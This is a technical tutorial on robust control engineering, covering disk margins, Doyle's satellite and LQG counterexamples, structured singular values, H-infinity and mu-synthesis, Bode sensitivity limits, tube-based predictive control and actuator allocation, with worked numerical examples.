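
By the classical margins, the last loop looks about as robust as the drone. Its disk margin is less than a quarter as large.

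Small phase errors reduce gain margin gradually. In an example from MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins*, a loop tolerates gain changes of about 4 dB in either direction when the phase is exact, but only about 3 dB when the phase may also vary by 17 degrees.

The formula also gives a margin at each frequency, which shows where the loop is weak. In one of Seiler and colleagues' examples, the margin is small near the frequency where the loop gain crosses one, as usual, but also near a resonance at 10 rad/s. The engineer can compare the margin at each frequency with the size of the model error there.

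Other versions of the disk differ in whether they allow larger gain increases or larger decreases. In one version, the disk margin is 1 divided by the peak of |T|, where T = L/(1 + L) is called the complementary sensitivity. This margin is the limit on relative error from the actuator example when the error bound is the same at every frequency.

### A satellite that passes every single-channel test

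Engineers have traditionally tested multi-channel systems one channel at a time, leaving the others at their nominal values. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes a military specification that required this, and objects that real errors are not limited to one channel. In an aircraft, the effectiveness of every control surface changes with altitude and speed, so all the loop gains change together.

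A spinning satellite shows how badly single-channel tests can mislead. John Doyle used the example in 1978, and MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* gives the equations. A cylinder spins about its axis at a constant rate, and two torques, u₁ and u₂, control its rotation rates p and q about the other two axes:

dp/dt = 10q + u₁ and dq/dt = −10p + u₂

The two measured outputs are mixtures of the rates:

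y₁ = p + 10q and y₂ = −10p + q

The controller u = −y gives dp/dt = −p and dq/dt = −q, so the two rates decay independently, each with a time constant of one second.

Now suppose that the two actuators have relative gain errors e₁ and e₂. The equations become

dp/dt = −(1 + e₁)p − 10e₁q
dq/dt = 10e₂p − (1 + e₂)q

and the stability of the loop depends on the roots of

s² + (2 + e₁ + e₂)s + 1 + e₁ + e₂ + 101e₁e₂

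The loop is stable when both the coefficient of s and the constant term are positive. If only the first actuator is wrong, e₂ = 0 and the polynomial factors into (s + 1)(s + 1 + e₁). The loop is stable for every e₁ above −1, so the gain can rise without limit or fall almost to zero. The phase margin is 90 degrees. The second channel gives the same results, so the design passes every single-channel test easily.

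With e₁ = −0.1 and e₂ = 0.1, however, the constant term is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so one root moves to +0.005 and the satellite is unstable. The deviation doubles only every 139 seconds, so a short test might miss the instability. With errors of 20% in opposite directions, the deviation doubles every 0.7 seconds.

The term 101e₁e₂ explains the failure. To cancel the coupling between the axes, each command includes ten times the rotation rate about the other axis. A 10% error in that command leaves a residue equal to that rate, which is as large as the damping. If only one actuator is wrong, the residue passes from one axis to the other but does not return. If both are wrong and the errors have opposite signs, each axis drives the other and the motion grows. Two errors with the same sign leave the loop stable, even at 50%, so a test that raises or lowers both gains together would also miss the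 problem.

A multi-loop disk margin puts a separate factor f in each channel and lets the factors vary independently within disks of the same size. For the satellite, each channel tested alone has a disk margin of 2, the largest possible for a loop of this kind. Seiler and colleagues find a margin of only 0.0997 when both inputs vary together, which allows gains between 0.905 and 1.105. When the two sensors vary as well, the margin falls to 0.0498, which allows the gain in each of the four channels to change by about 5%.

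Most systems are less extreme. An aircraft controller in the same paper has a disk margin of 0.774 when the only error is at the plant's input. The margin falls to 0.428 when the vertical force and pitching moment in the aerodynamic model can also be wrong. The gain at each of the three points can then still change by a factor of 1.5.

Lehtomaki's doctoral thesis, *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis* (1981), criticises design methods that treat a multi-channel system as a set of nearly separate loops. These methods give good margins in coordinates that simplify the design, but the errors occur at the plant's actual inputs and outputs. The satellite controller has the same weakness, because it separates the axes only when both actuators are accurate.

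### The structured singular value

Computing a multi-loop margin requires a version of the small-gain theorem that takes the structure of the errors into account. Here Δ is again the diagonal block of separate errors. At a given frequency, the loop is on the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0, which means that some combination of signals returns unchanged after one trip around the loop. The structured singular value is

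μ(M) = 1 / (smallest size of Δ, within the given structure, for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

where the size of Δ is its largest diagonal entry in magnitude. If no such Δ exists, μ is zero. A large μ means that a small error can destabilise the loop, and the multi-loop disk margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies.

*The structured singular value* (Lall, 2001) shows that μ is at least the spectral radius of M (the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue) and at most the gain of M. The lower bound is exact when all channels have the same error, and the upper bound is exact when Δ can be any matrix.

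For the satellite with relative errors at its inputs, the matrix to test is the complementary sensitivity T = C/(s + 1), apart from a sign that does not affect μ. The matrix C = [1 10; −10 1] converts the rotation rates into the outputs. The gain of T is largest at zero frequency, where T = C. The eigenvalues of C are 1 ± 10j, and their magnitude, √101, is a lower bound on μ. The gain of C is an upper bound and also equals √101, so μ is √101, or about 10.05, and the smallest destabilising error is 1/10.05 = 0.0995. The polynomial gives the same limit, since errors of −e and +e make its constant term 1 − 101e², which reaches zero at e = 0.0995. The disk margin of 0.0997 differs slightly because it measures the size of a gain change by a different formula.

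The two bounds can also lie far apart. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans describe a plant with one-way coupling:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ + bu₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂

Suppose that u = −x and b = 50. Separate gain errors in the two actuators cannot destabilise this loop unless one of them reverses an actuator's sign, and μ never exceeds 0.5. But the gain of T peaks at 14.4, so if Δ can be any matrix, an error of size 0.07 can destabilise the loop. For example, if 9% of the first command leaks into the second actuator with its sign reversed, the coupling multiplies the leak by 50. This adds −4.5u₁ to the first equation, which outweighs the intended u₁, so the first command works backwards and the loop is unstable. The robustness that μ measures therefore applies only to errors that fit the chosen structure, and an engineer who leaves out such a leak will overestimate how robust the loop is.

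### Why engineers compute bounds on μ

Computing μ from its definition requires a search over all combinations of errors, and this search can get stuck at a combination that is not the worst. Engineers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on μ.

The upper bound on μ comes from a change of units. Measuring one channel's signals in different units changes the gain of M but not a diagonal Δ, because each error's input and output are rescaled by the same factor. The gain of the rescaled M is still an upper bound on μ, so software searches for the units that make it smallest. In the one-way example, T at zero frequency is [0.5 12.5; 0 0.5]. Suitable units make the 12.5 entry as small as desired, which lowers the upper bound from 12.5 towards the true value of μ, 0.5.

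Finding the best units is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor answer. Helmersson's lecture slides, *Robust Multivariable Control*, put the typical gap between the resulting upper bound and μ at 15%. The upper bound gives a safe lower limit on the error the system can tolerate. The lower bound on μ comes from an actual destabilising error, so the engineer can see what to fix. Software usually computes both bounds at a list of chosen frequencies and can miss a narrow peak between two of them.

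*A Dual Formulation of Mixed and on the Losslessness of Scaling* (Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu, 1997) proves that the upper bound is guaranteed to be exact when 2r + c is at most 3, where r counts the scalar errors that are real or that repeat in several channels, and c counts the remaining complex errors. When the satellite has errors only at its inputs, c = 2 and the bound is exact. When it has errors at its outputs too, c = 4 and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the drone with an uncertain mass, actuator and sensor, because r = 2 and c = 1.

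Real parameters such as mass make μ hard to bound tightly. Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within any fixed factor of μ for every problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the worst cases, so the bounds may still be good for a typical machine. When the lower and upper bounds for a particular system are close, both are accurate.

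### Repairing the satellite controller

The analysis also points to a better controller. The original one has a peak gain of √101 because it feeds back the outputs, which contain each rotation rate ten times over. The engineer can recover the rates themselves by multiplying the outputs by C⁻¹, and then use

u = −kC⁻¹y

This makes u₁ = −kp and u₂ = −kq, so the controller now only damps each axis and leaves the natural coupling unchanged. The complementary sensitivity at the inputs becomes k(sI − A + kI)⁻¹, where A = [0 10; −10 0] contains the coupling. Its gain at frequency ω is the larger of k/√(k² + (ω − 10)²) and k/√(k² + (ω + 10)²), which peaks at 1 when ω = 10. The tolerated error at the inputs therefore rises from 0.0995 to 1, for any positive k and any structure of Δ. The same limit holds when only the two outputs have errors, because C only rotates and scales the signals.

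The polynomial confirms the result. With actuator errors e₁ and e₂, it is now

s² + k(2 + e₁ + e₂)s + k²(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) + 100

All its coefficients are positive as long as both errors are above −1. With k = 1 and the errors of −0.1 and 0.1 that destabilised the first design, the constant term is 100.99.

The new design no longer keeps the axes separate, so a disturbance about one axis causes an oscillation at 10 rad/s that passes back and forth between them as it decays. The redesign also doesn't improve tolerance to delay. If both commands are delayed by the same amount, the original loop becomes unstable at a delay of 0.152 s and the new one, with k = 1, at 0.143 s. At 11 rad/s, a delay of 0.143 s is a quarter of a cycle and causes a relative error of 1.4, above the tolerated limit of 1.

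### Errors that are nonlinear or change with time

The μ calculations assume that each error is linear and does not change during operation, which can be too optimistic. For example, a lightly damped spring is stable at every fixed stiffness, but its oscillations can grow if the stiffness rises and falls at twice the spring's natural frequency. Helmersson warns that the lower bound on μ is not valid for parameters that vary slowly.

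Integral quadratic constraints cover such errors. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* traces them to the work of Vladimir Yakubovich and George Zames, and *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) describes the central idea as capturing an uncertain component through energy relations between its input and output. In the simplest form, a component with input z and output w satisfies the constraint defined by a matrix Π if

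∫₀ᵀ [z; w]ᵀ Π [z; w] dt ≥ 0

for every possible input. *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) gives the example of a component whose gain is at most β. Its constraint is that the integral of β²z² − w² is never negative. The proof of stability then uses this inequality and needs no other description of the component.

Consider the drone with k = 5, no delay and a desired speed of zero. The commanded push is z = −5v, and suppose that the actuator delivers z + w, where w is an unknown error no larger than z at any moment. The actuator's gain may then wander between 0 and 2, as fast as it likes and in any pattern. The speed obeys dv/dt = −5.5v + w, and the constraint is 25v² − w² ≥ 0. Take V = v²/2 as a measure of the deviation. Its rate of change is

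dV/dt = −5.5v² + vw = −(3v² − vw + 0.1w²) − 0.1(25v² − w²)

The first bracket is positive unless v and w are both zero, and the constraint keeps the second bracket nonnegative. V therefore falls until the drone stops. This makes V a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves stability. In larger problems, software searches for V and the multiplier (0.1 here) simultaneously.

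A gain limit alone allows for many components that could never occur, so the result may be conservative. Engineers can narrow the description by adding constraints, since a sum of valid constraints with positive multipliers is also valid. They can also filter z and w before forming the integral, which lets the constraint depend on frequency. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) develops such constraints for constant and varying delays, and combines them with models that are nonlinear or whose parameters change during operation. The nonlinear units of a neural network also satisfy quadratic constraints.

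## Designing a controller that tolerates the stated errors

Inspecting the equations was enough to repair the satellite controller, but this rarely works for a plant with dozens of states. Engineers usually compute the controller by optimisation instead, and its robustness then depends on the quantity they choose to minimise.

### Optimal control with every state measured

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard optimal controller for a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu. It minimises

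∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where the matrix Q sets the cost of deviations and R the cost of control effort. When sensors measure every state, the best controller is u = −Kx, with a constant matrix K that software finds by solving a quadratic matrix equation called a Riccati equation. For the 1 kg drone with the cost qv² + u², the result is k = √(0.25 + q) − 0.5, so the familiar setting k = 5 is optimal for q = 30.

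This controller has good stability margins, although the cost function does not include them. At each plant input, the loop gain satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L stays at least 1 away from the critical value −1. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain rises by any factor or falls to just above half, or if the phase shifts by less than 60 degrees. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses this inequality to guarantee the input margins of a flight controller at every design point. The guarantee does not cover the sensors. Adding a disturbance estimator to the design leaves the input margins unchanged but introduces an upper gain limit of 32 dB, a factor of 40, at the yaw-rate sensor.

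The result also assumes that the controller acts continuously and without delay. For a plant that moves in time steps, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), the optimal command is close to u = −ax when the objective barely penalises control effort. If the actuator multiplies this command by m, the next state is a(1 − m)x, and the loop is stable only if m is within 1/a of 1. For a = 10, a gain error of 10% is enough to destabilise the loop.

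### Doyle's counterexample

Most plants have states that no sensor measures. A Kalman filter estimates them by running a copy of the nominal model and correcting it with each measurement. Feeding its estimates to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which has the lowest average cost of any controller when the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian. In 1978, John Doyle showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins at all. His plant is

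dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

with one sensor, y = x₁ + noise. The sensor noise has intensity 1, the disturbance w has intensity σ, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times the measurement error, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the actuator deliver m times the command while the filter still assumes m = 1. The closed loop has four states, and the last two coefficients of its characteristic polynomial are

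d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)fd and 1 − (m − 1)fd

Both must be positive for stability. The second requires m to stay below 1 + 1/(fd).

With q = σ = 60, f and d are both 10, so the upper limit is 1.01. An actuator just over 1% too strong destabilises the optimal loop. With the same q and both states measured, the regulator alone tolerates any m above 0.2. With the estimator, the loop gain at zero frequency is −100/101, so a 1% increase moves it to −1. Raising q or σ increases f or d and brings the limit closer to 1.

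Changing the weights does not fix this design. As q and σ approach zero, f and d approach 4, and the upper limit is still only 1.0625. The first coefficient also rules out any m below 0.875, whatever the weights, and the full stability test is stricter.

The example depends on the unusual assumption that one disturbance enters both equations equally. Suppose the engineer instead designs the filter as if the disturbance entered only the second equation, alongside the actuator, and sets its intensity to one million. With q = 1, the loop then tolerates gains from 0.52 to 6.05 and has a phase margin of 51 degrees. At still higher intensities, the margins approach those of the regulator with both states measured. This technique, called loop transfer recovery, works because a filter designed for large disturbances at the actuator relies less on its model of the actuator. However, the filter gain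 on the second state rises from 10 to about 1,050, so the controller reacts much more strongly to sensor noise. Moving the disturbance is not enough by itself, because at an intensity of 1 the loop tolerates only gains from 0.91 to 1.08.

The same weakness can affect model predictive control, which plans over a short horizon at every time step and applies only the first command. When it is not at its limits on states or commands, a predictive controller with a quadratic cost and a suitable terminal cost behaves like the linear-quadratic regulator. Many stability proofs for model predictive control assume that the state is known exactly. When a Kalman filter estimates the state, such a proof gives no margin for the complete loop, so the engineer has to compute one with the filter included. Some research, such as *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025),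 aims for guarantees using only measured outputs.

Learning controllers for fragile problems can also take a lot of data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied a discrete-time variant of Doyle's plant in which the strength of the actuator is unknown. They proved a lower bound on the extra cost of any method that turns previously recorded data into a linear controller. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of recordings and scales as σ^(−3/2), where σ now stands for both the penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore requires about 1,000 times as much data for the same extra cost. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements does not avoid the bound. When data are plentiful, fitting a model and treating it as exact comes within a factor of two of the bound,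 so a more sophisticated algorithm could gain little.

### H-infinity design

LQG minimises an average cost for one model, whereas H-infinity design minimises a worst-case gain in which the engineer can include the model error.

The engineer first expresses each requirement as a weight. For the drone, the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the ratio of speed error to commanded speed. Suppose the error must stay below 5% for constant commands and must not exceed twice the command at any frequency. The weight W_S = (0.5s + 10)/(s + 0.5) turns this into |W_S S| < 1. The second weight, W_T, is the simple one found earlier for the actuator's gain error and delay. Robust stability requires |W_T T| < 1, where T = L/(1 + L).

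Next, the engineer combines the nominal model and the weights into one system, called the generalised plant. Its inputs are the outside signals and the controller's commands, and its outputs are the weighted errors and the measurements. Software then searches for the stabilising controller that minimises the gain from outside signals to weighted errors. The standard method is to pick a target for this gain, solve two Riccati equations to check whether any controller achieves it, and lower the target until none does.

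For the drone, the gain is the peak of √(|W_S S|² + |W_T T|²) over frequency. In the table, the controller is just a single number k so that readers can check the calculation by hand.

| k | Peak of \|W_S S\| | Peak of \|W_T T\| | Peak combined gain | Peak of \|W_S S\| + \|W_T T\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
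| 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.43 |

A setting of k = 5 is too inaccurate, and k = 60 leaves no tolerance for actuator error. The combined gain is lowest near k = 16, where it is almost constant up to about 50 rad/s. A combined gain below one means the design meets both requirements. If the software finds a minimum above √2, no linear controller can meet both, and the engineer has to relax a weight or buy better hardware.

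The optimisation accounts only for the errors that the weights describe. If the weights omit an error, the resulting controller can depend on that error being absent, just as the LQG controller in Doyle's example depends on the actuator matching its model exactly.

### Robust performance and μ-synthesis

A controller can meet both requirements separately and still be too inaccurate for some plants in the uncertainty set. With k = 40, the nominal loop is accurate enough and the loop is stable for every actuator in the set. But near 75 rad/s, one of these actuators makes the speed error 3.5 times the command, and the limit there is 1.9. For a loop with one input and one output, robust performance requires the sum in the last column to stay below one. Of the five settings, only k = 16 achieves this.

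In multi-channel systems, μ replaces this sum. The engineer adds a fictitious error block that feeds the weighted errors back to the outside inputs. If the loop is stable with both this block and the model errors present, it also meets its error limits for every plant in the set.

μ-synthesis searches for a controller that makes μ small by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the units of the signals fixed and compute the H-infinity controller for the rescaled plant.
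2. Hold the controller fixed, find the units at each frequency that give the lowest upper bound on μ, and fit simple transfer functions to them.

The engineer repeats the steps until the bound stops falling. Software can solve each step reliably, but alternating between them may not find the best controller. The fitted transfer functions also add states to the controller in every round.

Rescaling matters most when an error cannot occur in the direction that looks worst. For the plant with one-way coupling, an H-infinity design without rescaling would slow the loop to protect against a leak between the actuators, even if the engineer had ruled out that leak.

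### Loop shaping

In H-infinity loop shaping, the engineer first adds filters before or after the plant to make the loop gain high at low frequencies, for accuracy, and low at high frequencies, where the model is poor. Software then computes the controller that best tolerates errors in the shaped plant.

The method writes the shaped plant as a ratio N/M of two stable transfer functions and allows errors in both, with combined size below ε. This description replaces the relative error used so far and covers a plant that is stable in the model but unstable in reality, or the reverse, which a stable relative error cannot. A formula gives the largest achievable ε before the engineer computes any controller. For a loop with one input and one output, ε = 0.3 guarantees stability for gain changes of up to a factor of 1.86 in either direction, or for phase changes of up to 35 degrees. If the largest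 achievable ε is much smaller than this, the chosen loop shape conflicts with the plant.

Loop shaping suits engineers who know which loop shape they want but have no detailed list of errors. Weighted H-infinity design is more direct when the specification already sets limits on S and T. μ-synthesis takes the most modelling work, but is worth it when several errors of known size enter at different places.

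Aircraft have flown with such controllers since the 1990s. *VSTOL First Flight on an H∞ Control Law* (Hyde, Glover and Shanks, 1995) reports successful tests on a Harrier jump jet. Hyde's *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier* reports that the design used loop shaping and that the designers learned how to choose weights by working on the application. *Various H∞ Controllers for the Bell 205* (Postlethwaite, Prempain and colleagues, 2002) describes flight tests of several designs on a helicopter, all of them stable. *Integrated Modeling and Robust Control for Full-Envelope Flight of Robotic Helicopters* (La Civita, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2003) describes high-speed manoeuvres flown on an autonomous Yamaha R-50 with a loop-shaping controller whose gains changed with the flight condition.

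The complexity of H-infinity controllers long discouraged their wider use. A standard one has as many states as the generalised plant, and *Structured Control for Future European Launchers* (2017) describes this high order as an obstacle to implementing such controllers on rockets, even when they performed well. Newer software lets the engineer fix the controller's structure first, such as a few gains and filters, and then tunes only its parameters. This search is not convex, so it may miss the best solution.

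*Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites* (Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues, 2015) applies structured design to the orbit controller of Rosetta, the European comet probe. Shortly before the probe went into hibernation in 2011, engineers discovered that one of its thrusters pointed in the wrong direction. They designed new controllers in March 2014 and uploaded them in May, before the final approach to the comet. *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle* (Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues, 2017) also lists the French satellite Microscope and piloted flight tests among the uses of structured design.

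### Limits that no controller can remove

Some performance targets are impossible for a given plant and its hardware. Hendrik Bode found the best-known limit. In the form given by Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode Integral*, a stable closed loop whose loop gain eventually falls faster than 1/ω satisfies

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles)

An unstable pole p describes a motion that grows as e^(pt) without control. If the loop has no unstable poles, the integral is zero, so any reduction of errors at some frequencies must be balanced by amplification at others. This limit does not apply to the drone without delay or motor lag, because its loop gain falls only as 1/ω. It does apply once the lag of a real motor is included.

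*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the designer could spread the amplification thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein argues that real hardware makes this impossible, because engineers don't know the loop well enough to shape it above some frequency Ω, which he calls the available bandwidth. If |S| is constant up to Ω and equals one beyond it, its value below Ω is e^(πp/Ω), the lowest peak that any shape can achieve.

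Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the effect. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration, and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12 rad/s, the lowest possible peak of |S| is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 cm and 13 for 10 cm. A peak of 13 means that the loop gain passes within 0.08 of −1, so a tiny error is enough to make the stick fall.

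The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, is as hard to fly without automatic control as a one-foot stick is to balance. Its unstable pole was at 6 rad/s in some conditions, and Stein estimates its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s. If the controller must also reduce errors up to a frequency Ω₁, the peak of |S| is at least

exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ω)

With Ω₁ = 3 rad/s, this is about 1.7. The loop that Stein built to match this limit had a phase margin of 35 degrees, below the required 45. Several design teams had used modern synthesis software without noticing the limit. None of them found a design that met the specification, and they argued for a long time about who was at fault. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

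Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, reconstructed the X-29's loops from published models. In the normal digital control mode, the margins shrink as the aircraft becomes more unstable:

| Speed (Mach) | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak of \|S\| | Gain margins (dB) | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −9.6 and +13.5 | 49° |
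| 0.70 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −8.6 and +8.1 | 45° |
| 0.90 | 5.1 | 2.7 | −6.8 and +5.0 | 35° |

The two X-29s had a design below the standard margins, yet they made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Such a design can therefore be flyable when engineers know its weaknesses and measure its margins in flight.

Grauer also corrects Stein's explanation of the 40 rad/s limit, which Stein attributed to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the flight computer. The documents show that bending began at about 70 rad/s and that the computer was fast enough. The limit came from an actuator with a bandwidth of 20 rad/s, and a filter in the control law had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. The formula was too optimistic when applied to NASA's X-59 supersonic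 aircraft with a bandwidth guessed from its hardware. Grauer concludes that the formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set requirements.

Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. A delay sets an upper limit on bandwidth. Johansson's slides for *Control Theory and Practice* treat a delay of τ seconds as roughly equivalent to a right-half-plane zero at 2/τ, which makes the plant respond in the wrong direction at first. If the peak of |S| may not exceed 2, such a zero limits effective control to frequencies below about 1/τ, or 10 rad/s for a delay of 0.1 s.

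An unstable pole at s = p and a delay τ together limit the model error that any linear controller can tolerate. The plant's gain is infinite at s = p, so T = 1 there. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−pτ) to T at that point, so the remaining factors must equal e^(pτ), which forces the peak of |T| over frequency to be at least e^(pτ). The tolerated relative error, if it is the same at all frequencies, is therefore at most e^(−pτ). For a pole at 6 rad/s, this limit is 55% with a delay of 0.1 s and 17% with a delay of 0.3 s.

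A designer can use the same argument to check an uncertainty set before starting the design. The peak of |W_T T| is at least W_T(p), which reaches one at p = 48 rad/s for the drone's actuator. If a plant has a faster instability than this, no linear controller can stabilise it for every actuator in the set.

Training a controller does not remove these limits. For small deviations around an operating point, a smooth neural network acts like a linear controller, so the limits apply there. A network can respond differently to large deviations, but the same delay and actuators still constrain it.

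### Is worst-case design too cautious?

Critics of robust control argue that its designs are too conservative, because the worst combinations of errors almost never occur. The experience of the X-59 partly supports this objection. Its engineers began with margin requirements meant to cover the whole service life of a military aircraft, found them hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope, and justified lower margins for this aircraft and its mission.

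The alternative is to give each error a probability distribution and accept a small chance of failure. Suppose each of the original satellite controller's two actuator gains is equally likely to be anywhere within 10% of nominal, independently of the other. The design fails a worst-case analysis, but only about one satellite in 40,000 would be unstable. An engineer might reasonably accept that risk if a safer controller reduced performance too much.

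Random simulation, often called the Monte Carlo method, is the usual way to estimate such probabilities, and Grauer lists it among the analyses still preferred for aircraft. It can handle nonlinear models that μ cannot. In this example, though, a thousand simulations would most likely show no failures, so the engineer would not learn that a slightly larger error is dangerous. If the errors can reach 12%, the share of unstable satellites rises to about 2.7%. Calculating μ gives the boundary, 9.95%, directly.

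The estimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. With the same 12% range, no satellite is unstable if a shared power supply always makes both actuators wrong by the same amount. If a wiring fault always strengthens one actuator by as much as it weakens the other, 17% of satellites are unstable. Engineers can often bound each error from a data sheet, but they need far more data to establish how errors occur together. A worst-case guarantee does not require this information.

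## Preparing for actuator limits and for failed sensors and actuators

The margins and gain limits found so far hold only while every actuator delivers what the controller commands, to within the stated errors. But actuators have a maximum force, and both actuators and sensors can fail completely.

### When an actuator reaches its limit

An actuator saturates when a command exceeds the most it can deliver. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −2x. The closed loop is dx/dt = −x, so according to the linear analysis every deviation decays to zero. If the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction, that analysis is correct only up to |x| = 0.5. When |x| is between 0.5 and 1, the actuator is at its limit and x still returns to zero, but more slowly. When |x| is above 1, |x| grows whatever the controller does.

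Saturation acts like a drop in the loop gain. At x = 1 the controller commands −2 but the actuator delivers only −1, so the effective gain is half its nominal value. This loop is stable only above half its nominal gain, so x = 1 is the limit of the gain margin. Actuators also have rate limits, which reduce the gain and add lag.

A stable plant is less vulnerable to actuator limits than an unstable one. With k = 5 and no delay, the drone from the earlier examples stays stable even if its actuator's gain varies between 0 and 2, and saturation keeps that gain between 0 and 1. The drone therefore settles, but its error limits no longer hold. For example, in an 8 N headwind, a drone that can push with only 7 N drifts backwards at 2 m/s.

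Saturation causes a further problem when the controller contains an integrator, which adds up past errors to remove a steady offset. Suppose the drone should fly at 4 m/s but a 6 N headwind holds it to 2 m/s at full push. An integrator that adds 1 N per second for each 1 m/s of error accumulates 20 N in ten seconds, although the motors cannot deliver any of it. If the wind then stops, the drone passes 6.5 m/s before the command falls below the 7 N limit. Engineers call this accumulation windup and usually prevent it by stopping the integrator while the actuator is at its limit.

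### Planning inside a tube

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, so it can account for limits before reaching them. However, a plan that barely meets the limits for the nominal model may violate them when a disturbance occurs. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, notes that the stability of conventional predictive control may not be robust, mostly because of limits on the state.

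In the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), suppose x must stay strictly between −1 and 1 and the unknown disturbance w is at most 0.1 in magnitude. If the controller fixed all its commands in advance, the disturbances could add up to move x as far as 1 from its planned value after ten steps, so no plan of that length would be safe. In practice the controller measures x and corrects it at every step, and the plan should allow for those corrections.

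Tube-based predictive control does this by splitting the command into a plan and a correction. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, developed a widely used version. For the example, the planned state z follows z(t+1) = z(t) + v(t), with no disturbance, and the actual command is

u = v − 0.5(x − z)

The error e = x − z then obeys e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t). If |e| is at most 0.2, the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size, so an error that starts in this range stays there. The real state then stays in a tube of half-width 0.2 around the plan, and keeping |z| below 0.8 keeps |x| below 1 for any disturbance within its limit.

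The correction, which can reach 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, also uses some of the actuator's range. If the actuator's limit is 0.5, the plan may use at most 0.4.

When the disturbance can reach 0.5, the tube's half-width grows to 1 and leaves no room for a plan. A stronger correction, u = v − (x − z), would halve the tube's width and free some room for the state. But the correction could then need 0.5, the actuator's whole range, leaving none for planned movement.

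*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) extends the calculation to several states and uses optimisation to choose the correction. Software first computes a set R that the error cannot leave. It then shrinks the state limits by R and the actuator limits by the largest correction, and plans within these tighter limits. Because the software computes R in advance, planning is only slightly harder than it would be without disturbances.

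Their example is a plant with two states, a disturbance of up to 0.5 in each, and upper limits of 1.85 and 2 on the states. Computing R from their published matrix shows that the tube takes up exactly half of each limit, so the plan must stay below 0.925 and 1. The correction needs up to 0.88 out of the actuator's limit of 2.4. These are large reductions in what the plan can use, but the disturbance in the example is also large.

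At each step, the controller chooses the plan's starting point as well as the commands. The measured state must lie within the tube around that starting point. Raković and Mayne prove that if a plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step, and that the state converges to the set R around the target. The state may not reach the target itself, because the disturbance never stops. The proof assumes a known linear model, exact state measurements and a correct limit on the disturbance w.

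### Sharing work among surplus actuators

Many vehicles have more actuators than they strictly need. Control allocation divides the total force and moment that the controller demands among them. Suppose that three actuators produce

force = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and moment = u₁ − u₃

and each can deliver between −2 and 2. A demand for a force of 3 and no moment has many solutions, because adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the commands changes neither the force nor the moment. The solution (1, 1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, and a simple formula finds it.

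The formula ignores actuator limits. For a force of 4 and a moment of 2, it gives the commands (2.33, 1.33, 0.33). If the first actuator is limited to 2, cutting its command to that limit reduces the force to 3.67 and the moment to 1.67, even though the commands (2, 2, 0) would meet the demand exactly. Engineers therefore often compute the commands at each time step by solving a small optimisation problem that includes the limits.

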